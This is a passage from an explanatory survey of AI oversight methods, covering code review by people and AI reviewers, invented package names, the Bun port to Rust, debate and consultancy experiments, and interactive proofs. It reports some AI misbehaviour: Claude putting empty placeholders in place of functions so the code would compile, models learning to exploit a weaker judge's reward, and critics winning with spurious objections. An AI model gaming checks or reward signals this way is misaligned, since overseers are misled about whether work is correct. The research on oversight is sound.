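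Some of Sauron's lead comes from having more evidence, because the standard version of Gandalf doesn't read the log. In a separate test with planted faults, Sauron caught 97% of them and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean versions. It also beat versions of the competing systems that could read the full log, so access to the evidence doesn't explain the whole difference. These figures are for the complete system and don't measure the locators' contribution separately.

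The designs cover different parts of the job:

| Design | Source exists | Words or values match | Supports the claim | Reliable and current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation lookup | Yes | No | No | No |
| Matched quotation | Yes, if the software fetches the source itself | Yes | No | No |
| Locator with a separate checker | Yes | Yes | Usually, by a model's judgement | No |
| Citator | Yes | No | No | Whether it is still good law |

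Sauron's tests didn't require a reliability check, because they ran in a simulated environment where the account data was correct by design. If a real bank had recorded the Amazon purchases twice, a report that copied the wrong total would match its source and pass. A cryptographic signature could prove that the data came from the bank, but the total would still be wrong.

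## Code review: what a diff shows and what it leaves out

A reviewer can run a program as well as read it, which is an advantage over cited answers. Before a change goes into a shared program, many teams run automated tests on it and have a colleague or an AI system read the *diff*. A diff lists the lines the change adds, marked with a plus sign, and the lines it removes, marked with a minus sign. The reviewer doesn't have to reread the whole program, but the diff leaves out the code the change depends on, the outside services it calls, the settings it will run under and, often, the reason for making it.

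### Ten lines with four faults

This invented diff adds a Python function that refunds a year of monthly payments:

```
 1 + from easy_receipts import make_receipt
 2 +
 3 + def refund_year(customer, bank, log):
 4 +     """Refund all 12 monthly payments."""
 5 +     for month in range(1, 12):
 6 +         dollars = customer.payments[month]
 7 +         bank.refund(customer.id, dollars)
 8 +         receipt = make_receipt(customer, dollars)
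 9 +         assert log.save(month, receipt)
10 +     return "refunded"
```

| Fault | Reading the diff | Lookup | Running the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 5 skips December | Finds it | Not needed | Finds it if a test counts the refunds |
| Line 1 names a package that doesn't exist | Misses it | The package registry | Finds it, unless somebody has registered the name |
| Line 7 sends dollars to a bank that counts in cents | Misses it | The bank's documentation | Finds it only with the bank's own test system |
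| Line 9 does nothing in production | Misses it, unless the reader knows the settings | The production settings | Finds it only under those settings |

In Python, `range(1, 12)` stops at 11. A reader who knows this can see that line 5 contradicts line 4. If line 4 had read only "Refund payments", the reader couldn't have told whether leaving out December was a mistake.

The bank will treat 40 as a number of cents, so a customer who is owed $40 will get only 40 cents. Tests may well miss this, because programmers usually test against a stand-in for the bank. If the person who wrote line 7 also wrote the stand-in, the stand-in probably uses dollars too.

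Line 9 uses `assert`, which stops the program if the expression after it is false. Python has an option that skips every `assert` line to save time. The code works on the programmer's machine, where that option is off, but if the company uses it in production, the program never calls `log.save` and the refunds go out unrecorded.

### What human reviewers find

For *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird watched and interviewed developers at Microsoft, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Among both programmers and managers, 44% said their top reason for reviewing code was to find defects. But only 78 of the comments (14%) were about defects, while about twice as many suggested tidier or more readable code. Of the comments about defects, 65 concerned small logic errors, such as a wrong condition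 or a forgotten special case, and only five concerned security.

Missing context seems to explain much of this. Developers told Bacchelli and Bird that the hardest part of a review was understanding the change, especially the reason for it. In the survey, 91% of the programmers said unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, typically deeper and more likely to catch subtle defects. Reviewers often stopped reading and went to talk to the author. A colleague who had worked with the bank before might spot the cents in the refund function immediately.

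The 14% is a share of comments, so it doesn't show what share of the defects the reviewers caught. Experiments can measure that by planting known faults, but they tend to remove the context. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, used short standalone files that people could review in ten minutes, and removed lines that depended on other files. Such a file can contain an error like a skipped December, but not a misunderstanding about code elsewhere in the project.

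An AI system's comments don't automatically help reviewers find more issues. In an experiment for *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), some reviewers started from a review by ChatGPT, some from a review that listed every planted issue, and some from nothing. Those who received the complete list usually kept all of it. ChatGPT missed more than half of the planted issues on average, and reviewers who started from its review didn't make up for the omissions. They found no more of the planted issues than those who started from nothing.

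### CriticGPT

OpenAI had better results with a model trained to criticise code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4, on this task and used it to review code written by ChatGPT. To get code with known faults, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe each one as if they had caught it in review. They also asked the contractors to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

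Contractors from the same pool then reviewed code without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each program, and could run the code and consult manuals. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, even though the bugs had been selected to favour ones that AI critics sometimes miss. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors writing fewer comments, but also to some bugs being difficult and to the contractors not knowing particular software libraries well enough.

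In one example, a function was supposed to open only files inside a folder called `/safedir`, and it checked whether the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT generated a comment that someone could get around this check with a similarly named folder. A reader can confirm the bug from the comment in seconds, since `/safedir-old/notes.txt` starts with the same characters but is outside the folder.

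But CriticGPT also exaggerated other problems in the same program, and elsewhere it invented some. Both models invented problems far more often than people did, and critiques that included more real bugs also tended to include more false ones. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. Compared with CriticGPT alone, they caught about as many bugs and reported fewer invented ones, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms.

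CriticGPT also helped with tasks other than code. When it criticized ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless, a second rater who saw the criticism marked the answer down substantially in 24% of cases. Without the criticism, second raters gave similarly low marks to 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison is a little unfair because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT claimed to find a problem.

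An early critic gave contractors no significant help with hard programming puzzles, in which they had 20 minutes to pick the working solution from a pair without running either. The other tests used short programs and provided no way to look through a larger project, so they offer little evidence about faults that depend on code in other files.

### AI reviewers with the whole project

Teams now produce code much faster than they did in 2024. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites data on more than 10,000 developers in which review time per change rose by 91% in teams that used AI heavily. Many teams have added AI reviewers in response.

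*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) compared GPT-5 as a code reviewer with and without access to the rest of the project. With only the diff, it found many important problems but raised many false alarms. When it could read the whole project and run the code, it found more of the critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

At OpenAI, where a trained AI reviewer checks every code change, authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. For changes written entirely by the company's coding agent, the figure was 46%. These percentages suggest many of the comments were worth reading, but they don't count the bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues chose to accept more missed bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time.

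*CR-Bench-v2* (2026) measures both the share of a tool's comments that are useful and the share of known defects it detects. It rated 78.0% of the comments by Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the tool detected only 8.1% of the defects. The best systems detected about a third. The exact figures are uncertain because a language model chose which defects were fair to include and wrote the reference comments. Still, a team that judged Gemini Code Assist only by how useful its comments were would badly overrate it.

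Field trials have also found that AI comments can take extra time. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), after fifteen days of use, only four of nine developers said an AI reviewer had saved them time. In a trial at Meta, described in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), reviews took longer when reviewers saw AI-suggested fixes, because they felt obliged to check those too.

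Shen and colleagues tested whether a reviewer could catch faulty code that had already passed its tests. They took 90 changes that AI agents had written to fix reported problems in Django, a Python framework for building websites. All 90 passed the original tests, but 55 were counted as wrong, mostly because they failed a stricter set. Three Claude models reviewed each change at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering. The models could read the project and write and run their own tests, but had no internet access.

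| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | At high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

More effort seems to help, although the difference for Sonnet could be chance. Even the best setting accepted almost half of the wrong changes. Across all settings, the models rejected correct changes in only 27 of 315 reviews, or about 9%. Shen and colleagues report that about 17% of the Django changes that pass the original tests fail the stricter ones. At that rate, about 9% of the changes accepted by Opus at high effort would still be wrong. That is a useful reduction for little money (the 270 Opus reviews, across all three effort levels, cost about $23 in total), but an approval doesn't prove that the code works.

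Adding more reviewers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents all agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a particular security flaw, even though some of them had been told to argue against the claim. One test on the real software showed that the flaw didn't exist.

### Packages that don't exist

Most programs use packages, which are ready-made code that a programmer installs by name from a public registry. When a language model invents a package name, anyone can register it and upload malicious code. The next person who follows the model's advice installs that code. Security researchers call this *slopsquatting*.

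Joseph Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often models invent packages, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models available in 2023 and 2024. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and open-source models invented 21.7%. The overall rate was 19.7%, according to *PackMonitor* (2026). The models produced 205,474 different invented names, 81% of which were each produced by only one model.

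*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) ran the same prompts on five newer models and checked every name against the live registries. The models invented 3.6–5.0% of the packages they named, and DeepSeek V3.2, which has downloadable weights, was no worse than the commercial models. These rates are slightly low compared with the older study's because Churilov counted more strictly. A method closer to the old one gives 4.6–6.1%. This suggests that open models have improved a great deal, while commercial models have about the same rate as before. The models Churilov tested could not search a registry, and an agent that can should invent fewer names.

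Models sometimes describe nonexistent packages in detail. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) asked 17 models how to use a nonexistent package for loading settings from a file, and 16 of them answered as if it existed. DeepSeek V3.2 supplied an install command, a list of options and a security tip. The model with the lowest rate of invention in the study attributed another nonexistent package to Microsoft. As with the invented court cases, looking up the package takes seconds, but such details make readers less likely to do it.

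A registry lookup can make a real package look invented or a malicious one look safe. A Python package's name sometimes differs from its import name, so a reviewer who can't find `easy_receipts` should check whether the package is registered under another name. Churilov made this mistake in earlier versions, counting some correct names as invented. A name that does exist may belong to an attacker. Of 2,282 names the models had invented, 25 were in the registries about six months later, and at least one of those had carried malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. A reviewer therefore needs to find out who publishes a package and how long it has existed, much as the fact-checkers did with unfamiliar websites.

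### Porting Bun to Rust

Bun is a widely used tool for running and building JavaScript programs. Until 2026 most of it was written in Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and leaks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving it to Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many of those mistakes. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and works at Anthropic, supervised about 64 copies of Claude at a time. They translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days for around $165,000. The resulting diff added just over a million lines.

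Nobody could read a diff of that size in any reasonable time. Sumner read a lot of the code beside the original, but relied mainly on other checks:

- Rust's compiler reported about 16,000 errors in the first complete draft, and Claude worked through them.
- Two further copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code. They saw the diff but none of the writer's reasoning, and their instructions were to assume that the code was wrong.
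- Bun's existing tests make more than a million individual checks. They are written in TypeScript, so they could test the Rust version without any translation. Sumner merged the code only when every test passed on all six platforms, and he confirmed that the tests were really running.
- When he found a mistake, he usually changed the instructions that had produced it and ran that stage again, instead of correcting the code by hand.

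In one of the subtle bugs the reviewers caught, the new code released memory while an outside library was still using it. The code compiled and looked reasonable. Only a reader who knew that the library's "close" command finishes its work later could see the mistake, and Claude knew that without having to look it up.

By July, two months after the merge, users and developers had found 19 new faults, all since fixed. Most came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently. One was nearly the same as the fault on line 9 of the refund function. The Zig code did some necessary work inside an `assert`, and that work always ran. The Rust version used `debug_assert!`, which is removed from release builds along with everything inside it, so the feature worked in debug builds but broke in the version users get.

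Another involved a temporary value that Claude had left in place, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, and that exposed an off-by-one error the port had copied from the old code.

Nineteen faults is an impressive result for a change of this size, especially since the new version also fixed 128 old bugs. But the count includes only faults that people had noticed by July, before the full release. Bun was also an unusually favourable case because, unlike a team asking AI agents for a new product, its developers already had a huge set of tests and an old program that defined what the new one should do.

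### Code that carries a proof

Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to try, whereas a proof can cover every case. In 1997 the computer scientist George Necula proposed *proof-carrying code* as a way to run programs from strangers safely:

1. The person who will run the program publishes a safety policy, such as "never read memory that belongs to another program".
2. The author sends the program together with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
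3. Software on the receiving computer works out from the program itself what must be true for the policy to hold, and checks that the proof establishes it.
4. If the proof passes, the program can run at full speed without supervision.

The recipient can check the proof, so they don't have to trust the author. If someone alters the program on the way, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy. That makes this method attractive for code written by AI systems, whose honesty and competence are hard to judge. Experts used to take a very long time to write such proofs, but AI systems can now do much of the writing. For example, Anthropic's AI-written Lean proof about 3-SAT establishes that an algorithm is correct on every formula and stays within a stated running time. Ordinary software is harder to specify than 3-SAT because it interacts with banks, networks and users.

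Whether requiring a proof would catch the bug in the refund function depends on the policy. If the policy is that the function must never read outside the list of payments, the function obeys it, since months 1 to 11 are all in the list, but the customer still gets no refund for December. A stronger policy, that the function refunds each of the 12 payments once, would rule out line 5, because no valid proof could show that the code meets it.

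A specification of the function alone can't catch the cents error, because any proof about line 7 has to assume which unit the bank uses. If the assumption is dollars, a valid proof will show that the customer gets $40, but the bank will pay 40 cents. Somebody has to read the bank's documentation or send a test refund. The fault on line 9 could get through in a similar way if the proof assumed that Python runs every `assert`.

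Tests are specifications too, and a program can meet them without doing what anyone wanted. In the study by Wen and colleagues, some programs passed the students' own simple tests but failed the benchmark's. During the Bun port, Sumner told Claude to get all the parts to compile, and it put empty placeholders in place of some functions that wouldn't. The placeholders compiled but did nothing. Sumner had to tell the reviewers to reject workarounds that needed a long explanation.

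A test can also check for more than the problem report requires. When Shen and colleagues rechecked their labels, they found seven changes that had counted as wrong only because a test required a detail, such as the wording of a message, that the report never mentioned. After they corrected those, 55 changes still counted as wrong, but for 32 of them, the stricter test may have checked for something the report didn't require. Without those 32, the study no longer supports the conclusion that more effort helps a reviewer catch wrong code. Whether a reviewer was right to accept one of them depends on what the person who reported the problem wanted, and sometimes the only way to find out is to ask them.

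## Debate with the source text hidden and with it in view

A flaw is often easier to confirm than to find, so an overseer can have one AI system look for flaws in another's answer. In *debate*, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge, either a person or a weaker model. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. They supported it with an argument from complexity theory and hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. Experiments usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for one answer unopposed.

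An opponent can help the judge by bringing missing evidence, such as a sentence from a document the judge hasn't read, or by pointing out a faulty step in something the judge can already see. In the dosing example, an opponent could save the nurse a lookup by showing the line of the label that says 10 mg per kg. It could also point out that 15 × 62 isn't 830, but that wouldn't save the nurse a lookup.

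### A story that the judge can't read

The best-known experiments hide the evidence from the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used hard questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 28,000 characters each. The judge saw a question and two possible answers, but not the story. Two debaters who had the story each defended one answer. On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations, which the software highlighted to show the judge that they were word for word. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, but lost a little of their score for each extra round. In the consultancy version, a single consultant got twice the space and defended an answer that was right half the time.

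Most of the human debaters belonged to New York University's debate team. The researchers also tried GPT-4 in the same roles, always with human judges. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, then used the same kind of question with a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the researchers kept the one a model rated most persuasive.

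| Experiment | Who argued | Who judged | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | A language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The ten-point gap in the first row is only just significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers added consultancy partway through the project, so the two groups weren't perfectly matched. Still, these are large gains for judges who saw very little of the stories. Quotations in the human debates revealed 3.5% of the text on average.

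The judges' errors help explain why an opponent was useful. In 52% of the cases where judges of human consultants got the answer wrong, they had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Consultants quoted more per round than the two debaters did together, but they could leave out the lines that hurt their case, which an opponent has every reason to quote. An opponent who had the whole passage would probably have exposed the shortened quotation in the windmill meme that fact-checkers dealt with. But in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story.

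### What the quotation tool did

In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, software compared each quotation with the story, as it can with quotations in court filings. It marked an exact match as verified and anything else as unverified, and the judge's instructions were to trust only verified quotations. (Model judges sometimes believed the others anyway.)

To find out how much the tool mattered, the researchers ran three versions of the debates and consultancies with a model as the judge. Accuracy was lowest when the debaters could only argue, because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was higher when they could argue and quote, and highest when they could only quote. Although adding arguments to the quotations made this judge less accurate, the researchers kept them because they make a debate more natural for people to read.

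That result suggests debate helped here mainly by giving the judge evidence. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way to tell.

Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Better debaters gained more from arguing for the truth than from arguing against it. However, the models had all been through training that tends to make them honest, and a model trained to deceive might not follow the same pattern.

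### Code and puzzles in full view

Hiding the story guarantees that the judge lacks evidence, so these experiments can't show whether debate helps a judge who already has everything. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compared the two situations, with weaker models as judges. The type of task made a large difference:

- On reading questions with the text hidden, debate did better than letting the judge answer alone.
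- On tasks with nothing hidden, such as maths, coding, logic and questions involving images, the results were mixed. Debate didn't consistently beat the judge's own answers, and its advantage over consultancy was smaller.

Debate sometimes lowered accuracy. According to a later summary in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), this could happen when the judge was the same model as the debaters or a much weaker one.

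Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for what separates debate's successes from its failures. They used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 logic puzzles that require inferring a rule from example grids. A stronger model, the proposer, writes a solution and defends it. The same model, in the role of critic, then agrees or disagrees and gives reasons. A weaker model sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judges whether the solution is right. The consultancy version leaves out the critic. In both versions, no model has to defend a position it judges to be wrong.

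Suppose a program is meant to return the largest number in a list. It starts from 0 and switches to any larger number in the list, which looks reasonable. A critic can suggest testing it on −5 and −2. Neither number is larger than 0, so the program returns 0, but the right answer is −2. These two numbers are a certificate that the program is wrong, because the judge can work out the error from the page without trusting the critic.

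The researchers scored the judges by *macro-F1*. This measure combines the share of approved solutions that were right with the share of right solutions that the judge approved, does the same for rejections, and averages the two results. If 70 of 100 solutions are right, a judge that approves everything is correct 70% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.41. The table gives the change in macro-F1 in points on a scale of 100. Its last column gives the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had done some checking of its own.

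| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (could be chance) | 82% → 31% |
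| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% → 53% |

Debate can help when nothing is hidden. In the three successful pairings, the judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as before. Approving fewer wrong solutions is the more useful improvement if the verdicts will be used as training rewards, because rewarding wrong solutions teaches the model to produce more of them. The extra computing doesn't seem to explain the gain on code, because replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't close the gap.

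### A claim to check or a witness to believe

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution, and the judge must treat the critic's statements as claims to check, not testimony to summarise.

Both conditions held in the three successful pairings, and neither held in the other two. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic classified solutions no better than the judge, within the margin of error, so it could give the judge little help. The judges also did less checking once a critic had spoken. The gpt-oss judge checked for itself in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy but only 31% under debate.

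The experiment is also relevant to the dispute between Wentworth and Christiano about whether checking is easier than producing. In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at judging solutions than at writing them, scoring 76–91% as a checker but solving 60–74% of the problems on its own. But debate failed in two of those pairings, so a model that checks better than it solves isn't necessarily a useful critic for a particular judge.

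The two conditions are based on only five pairings, so they are a plausible hypothesis rather than an established rule, as the researchers acknowledge. Both conditions failed together, so the results don't show whether a good critic would help a judge who doesn't check. The checking rates cover only correct verdicts and therefore don't show what the judges did when the critic was wrong. In the successful pairings, the judges' scores ended up within three points of the critic's, which would also happen if the judges had copied its verdicts. The main evidence that they didn't copy is their written working.

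### Does arguing back help?

The full debate let each side reply after the opening statements, but these rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, judges who read only the openings reached the same verdict as judges who read everything 94–99% of the time. A single independent critique gave the full benefit with less computation. This makes sense if the critic's job is to point out a flaw, since a judge who has traced −5 and −2 through the program learns little from the proposer's defense.

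Khan and colleagues found that model judges that couldn't see the story did best after one or two rounds of debate. Human judges may need the extra rounds more. Michael and colleagues found that in a quarter of the human debates that were judged wrongly, the judge had stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other.

Rebuttals may also matter more when debate is part of training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. When the researchers also trained the same model to act as a critic, rewarding it when the judge rejected the solution, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. With the critic, the model's best accuracy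 was about 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the known right answers.

The model exploited an even weaker judge faster, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this. That result qualifies the finding that rebuttals add nothing, since a judge that critics can fool may need the solver's reply.

The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs its critiques grew long, the judge preferred long text, and the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 50 to 150 words, and they think debate training will probably end this way by default without some such restriction. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The judges in both experiments could see all the maths, so a capable and patient judge could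 have seen through the objections, but these judges often didn't.

### Facts that nobody could look up

A judge can settle a dispute about code or a puzzle by examining the code or puzzle itself. Carro and colleagues tested debate on facts that people can't work out, such as what the United States did about supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments. People recruited online chose the statement they believed, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Participants had instructions not to consult any other source, including the internet, chatbots and books. The debaters had no hidden text and no quotation tool, so readers had no source against which to check their claims.

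Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% among 92 people. Among the 80 people who questioned a single consultant instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The two groups started ten points apart, and a group that starts below 50% will tend to improve even if its members change their minds at random. The individual changes suggest that more than this happened. The percentages work out to these numbers of people:

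| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, then right | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Right at first, then wrong | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

After a debate, people who had been wrong were about three times as likely to switch as people who had been right. After a consultancy, the two groups switched at about the same rate, as one would expect if people tended to follow a consultant who might be defending either statement. Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate.

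The debate group's final accuracy, 53 out of 92, isn't clearly better than chance or than the consultancy group's 39 out of 80. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, and no subject experts checked them. Debate corrected many mistaken beliefs in this experiment, but a single reader's verdict would still be a poor basis for a decision.

### Why did people improve?

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. That is plausible, but the information came without proof, and the wrong side supplied information too. Their example debate offers a more specific explanation. One debater argued that the United States had restricted an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights, and mentioned Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976. The other replied that no aircraft could reliably reach such speeds for commercial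 use, and that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist.

A reader can't derive American aviation policy from this exchange. But many people have heard of Concorde, and once somebody mentions it, they can see that the opponent must be wrong. The debate let them check an external fact against their own memory.

This explanation works less well for other topics in the study. In one pair of statements, a European fusion experiment had either produced a record 59 megajoules of energy or never produced any. Most people don't know anything they could check that against, so they have to judge which account sounds more likely. The crowdworkers who read opposing explanations about Joe Torre were in the same position. Carro and colleagues don't report whether debate worked better on the more familiar topics, a comparison that would help to separate remembering from guessing.

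The false side may also have been unusually easy to spot. The rules required it to stick to a sweeping false belief, for example, that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. A more skilful liar would admit that Concorde existed and lie only about the policy. A reader who remembered Concorde would then have no reason to prefer either account.

### Models as judges of the same facts

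The same debates had mixed effects on model judges. The table shows how often each model chose the true statement when the researchers had given it no initial belief.

| Judge | Before the debate | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
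| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma are statistically significant. The larger models could already recall most of the facts, so a debate could add little information, and there were fewer wrong answers to correct than right answers that could become wrong. In the hidden-story experiments, by contrast, a model started near 50% because it had not been shown the story.

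Much of the small models' trouble came from the order of the arguments rather than from the facts. Gemma chose the true statement 67.7% of the time when the argument for it came first, and 27.3% when the same argument came second. For Llama the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. A judge this sensitive to order doesn't reliably check evidence or steps, so we can learn little from its results about either use of debate.

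The researchers also gave some models a false belief through their instructions, to imitate people who start out wrong. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1%, but made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4's. These results are hard to interpret, because the researchers told the models both to respond from the assigned belief and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. A model that kept the belief may just have been following the first instruction.

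### Forced positions and other explanations

These experiments also differ in whether the researchers told the models which side to take. Suppose a consultant would choose the right answer 90% of the time. A judge who always trusts the consultant will be right 90% of the time if the consultant chooses which answer to defend, but only 50% of the time if a coin toss decides. Michael and colleagues deliberately assigned the consultant's side at random, as a worst case for training on human approval, but this makes consultancy easy to beat.

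Assigned sides can't explain all of debate's success. In the study by Khan and colleagues, debate judges scored 28 points higher than people with no help, and that comparison doesn't involve consultancy. In the study by Elasky and colleagues, three pairings gained even though nobody was assigned a side.

Requiring debaters to keep defending their positions may, however, explain some of the failures. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested expert-level questions that two models had initially answered differently, with no hidden text. Judges were right 49.2% of the time when each model had to keep defending its own answer, and 62.1% of the time when the models could work through their disagreement and change sides.

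When a model changes its mind, the judge has less to do. In their mathematical analysis, Jiang and colleagues assume that the judge almost always accepts an answer both models support, and that the models are trying to find the truth. Some of the 13-point gain may therefore come from the models correcting each other, without the judge checking anything. These corrections can make answers more accurate, but they don't protect the judge when both models agree on a false dose or try to mislead.

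The choice of models matters at least as much as whether the source text is hidden. With the story hidden, debate between copies of GPT-4 did no better than consultancy, while debate between copies of GPT-4 Turbo beat consultancy by ten points. With the code in view, one pairing gained from debate and two didn't. Hiding the evidence is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for debate to work.

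None of these experiments varies only what the judge can see. A better test would give the same judges the same questions with the text hidden and with it in view, let the models choose their own sides, and include judges who get no help. The science-fiction stories may be too easy for this test. A model judge that could read them was right 92.5% of the time without any debate, so an opponent would have few errors to expose. Long contracts might work better, because a reader can see every clause and still draw the wrong conclusion.

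## Proof systems for computations that consult outside sources

Irving, Christiano and Amodei supported debate with an argument from complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory and other resources a problem requires. Researchers in that field have long asked how a weak checker can verify a long computation by a powerful but untrusted machine. They have very good methods for computations that need no outside information, but many of those methods stop working once the computation looks something up.

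### One random question

In an *interactive proof*, a prover makes a claim, and a verifier with much less computing power asks the prover questions before accepting or rejecting the claim. As in the prover-verifier game, an honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, and a dishonest prover must almost never convince the verifier of a false one.

The most powerful of these proofs rely on algebra. Suppose a prover claims that (x + 3)(x + 5) equals x² + 8x + 16 for every x. The verifier picks a whole number from 1 to 1,000 at random and substitutes it for x on both sides. If x is 10, the left side is 13 × 15 = 195 and the right side is 196, so the claim is false. Two different quadratic formulas can agree for at most two values of x, so a single random test catches any false claim of this kind at least 99.8% of the time.

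Logic can also be written as algebra, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "a and b" becomes a × b and "not a" becomes 1 − a. A claim about a vast number of true-or-false cases then becomes a claim about polynomials, which the verifier can test with numbers other than 0 and 1. Around 1990, researchers used this method to prove a theorem called IP = PSPACE, which says that a verifier with a modest amount of time can check any answer that a computer could find with a modest amount of memory, even if finding it takes exponentially long. The method works because one wrong value changes the polynomial almost everywhere, so a random question is likely to reveal the error.

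### Results that hold for any oracle

An oracle answers questions, but nobody can inspect how it works. It can stand for a database, the web or a person's judgement. A result *relativises* if it stays true when everyone involved can consult the same oracle, whatever it answers.

IP = PSPACE doesn't relativise, meaning that it can fail when both classes are given access to the same oracle. In its proof, the verifier asks about values such as a = 7, but an oracle only takes questions in which each variable is 0 or 1. Similarly, a safety register records whether a pump passed its inspection, but it has no entry for a pump whose result is 7.

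In *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, Fortnow recalls that he and Sipser constructed an oracle for which some claims of the type "no setting of these switches meets every condition" have no interactive proof. They then conjectured that some claims of this type have no interactive proof even without an oracle. In 1989 Fortnow and three colleagues disproved the conjecture by showing that, without an oracle, all claims of this type have interactive proofs.

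Relativising matters for oversight because the people who supervise AI systems rely on databases and human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, which holds that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety.

### A table with one false entry

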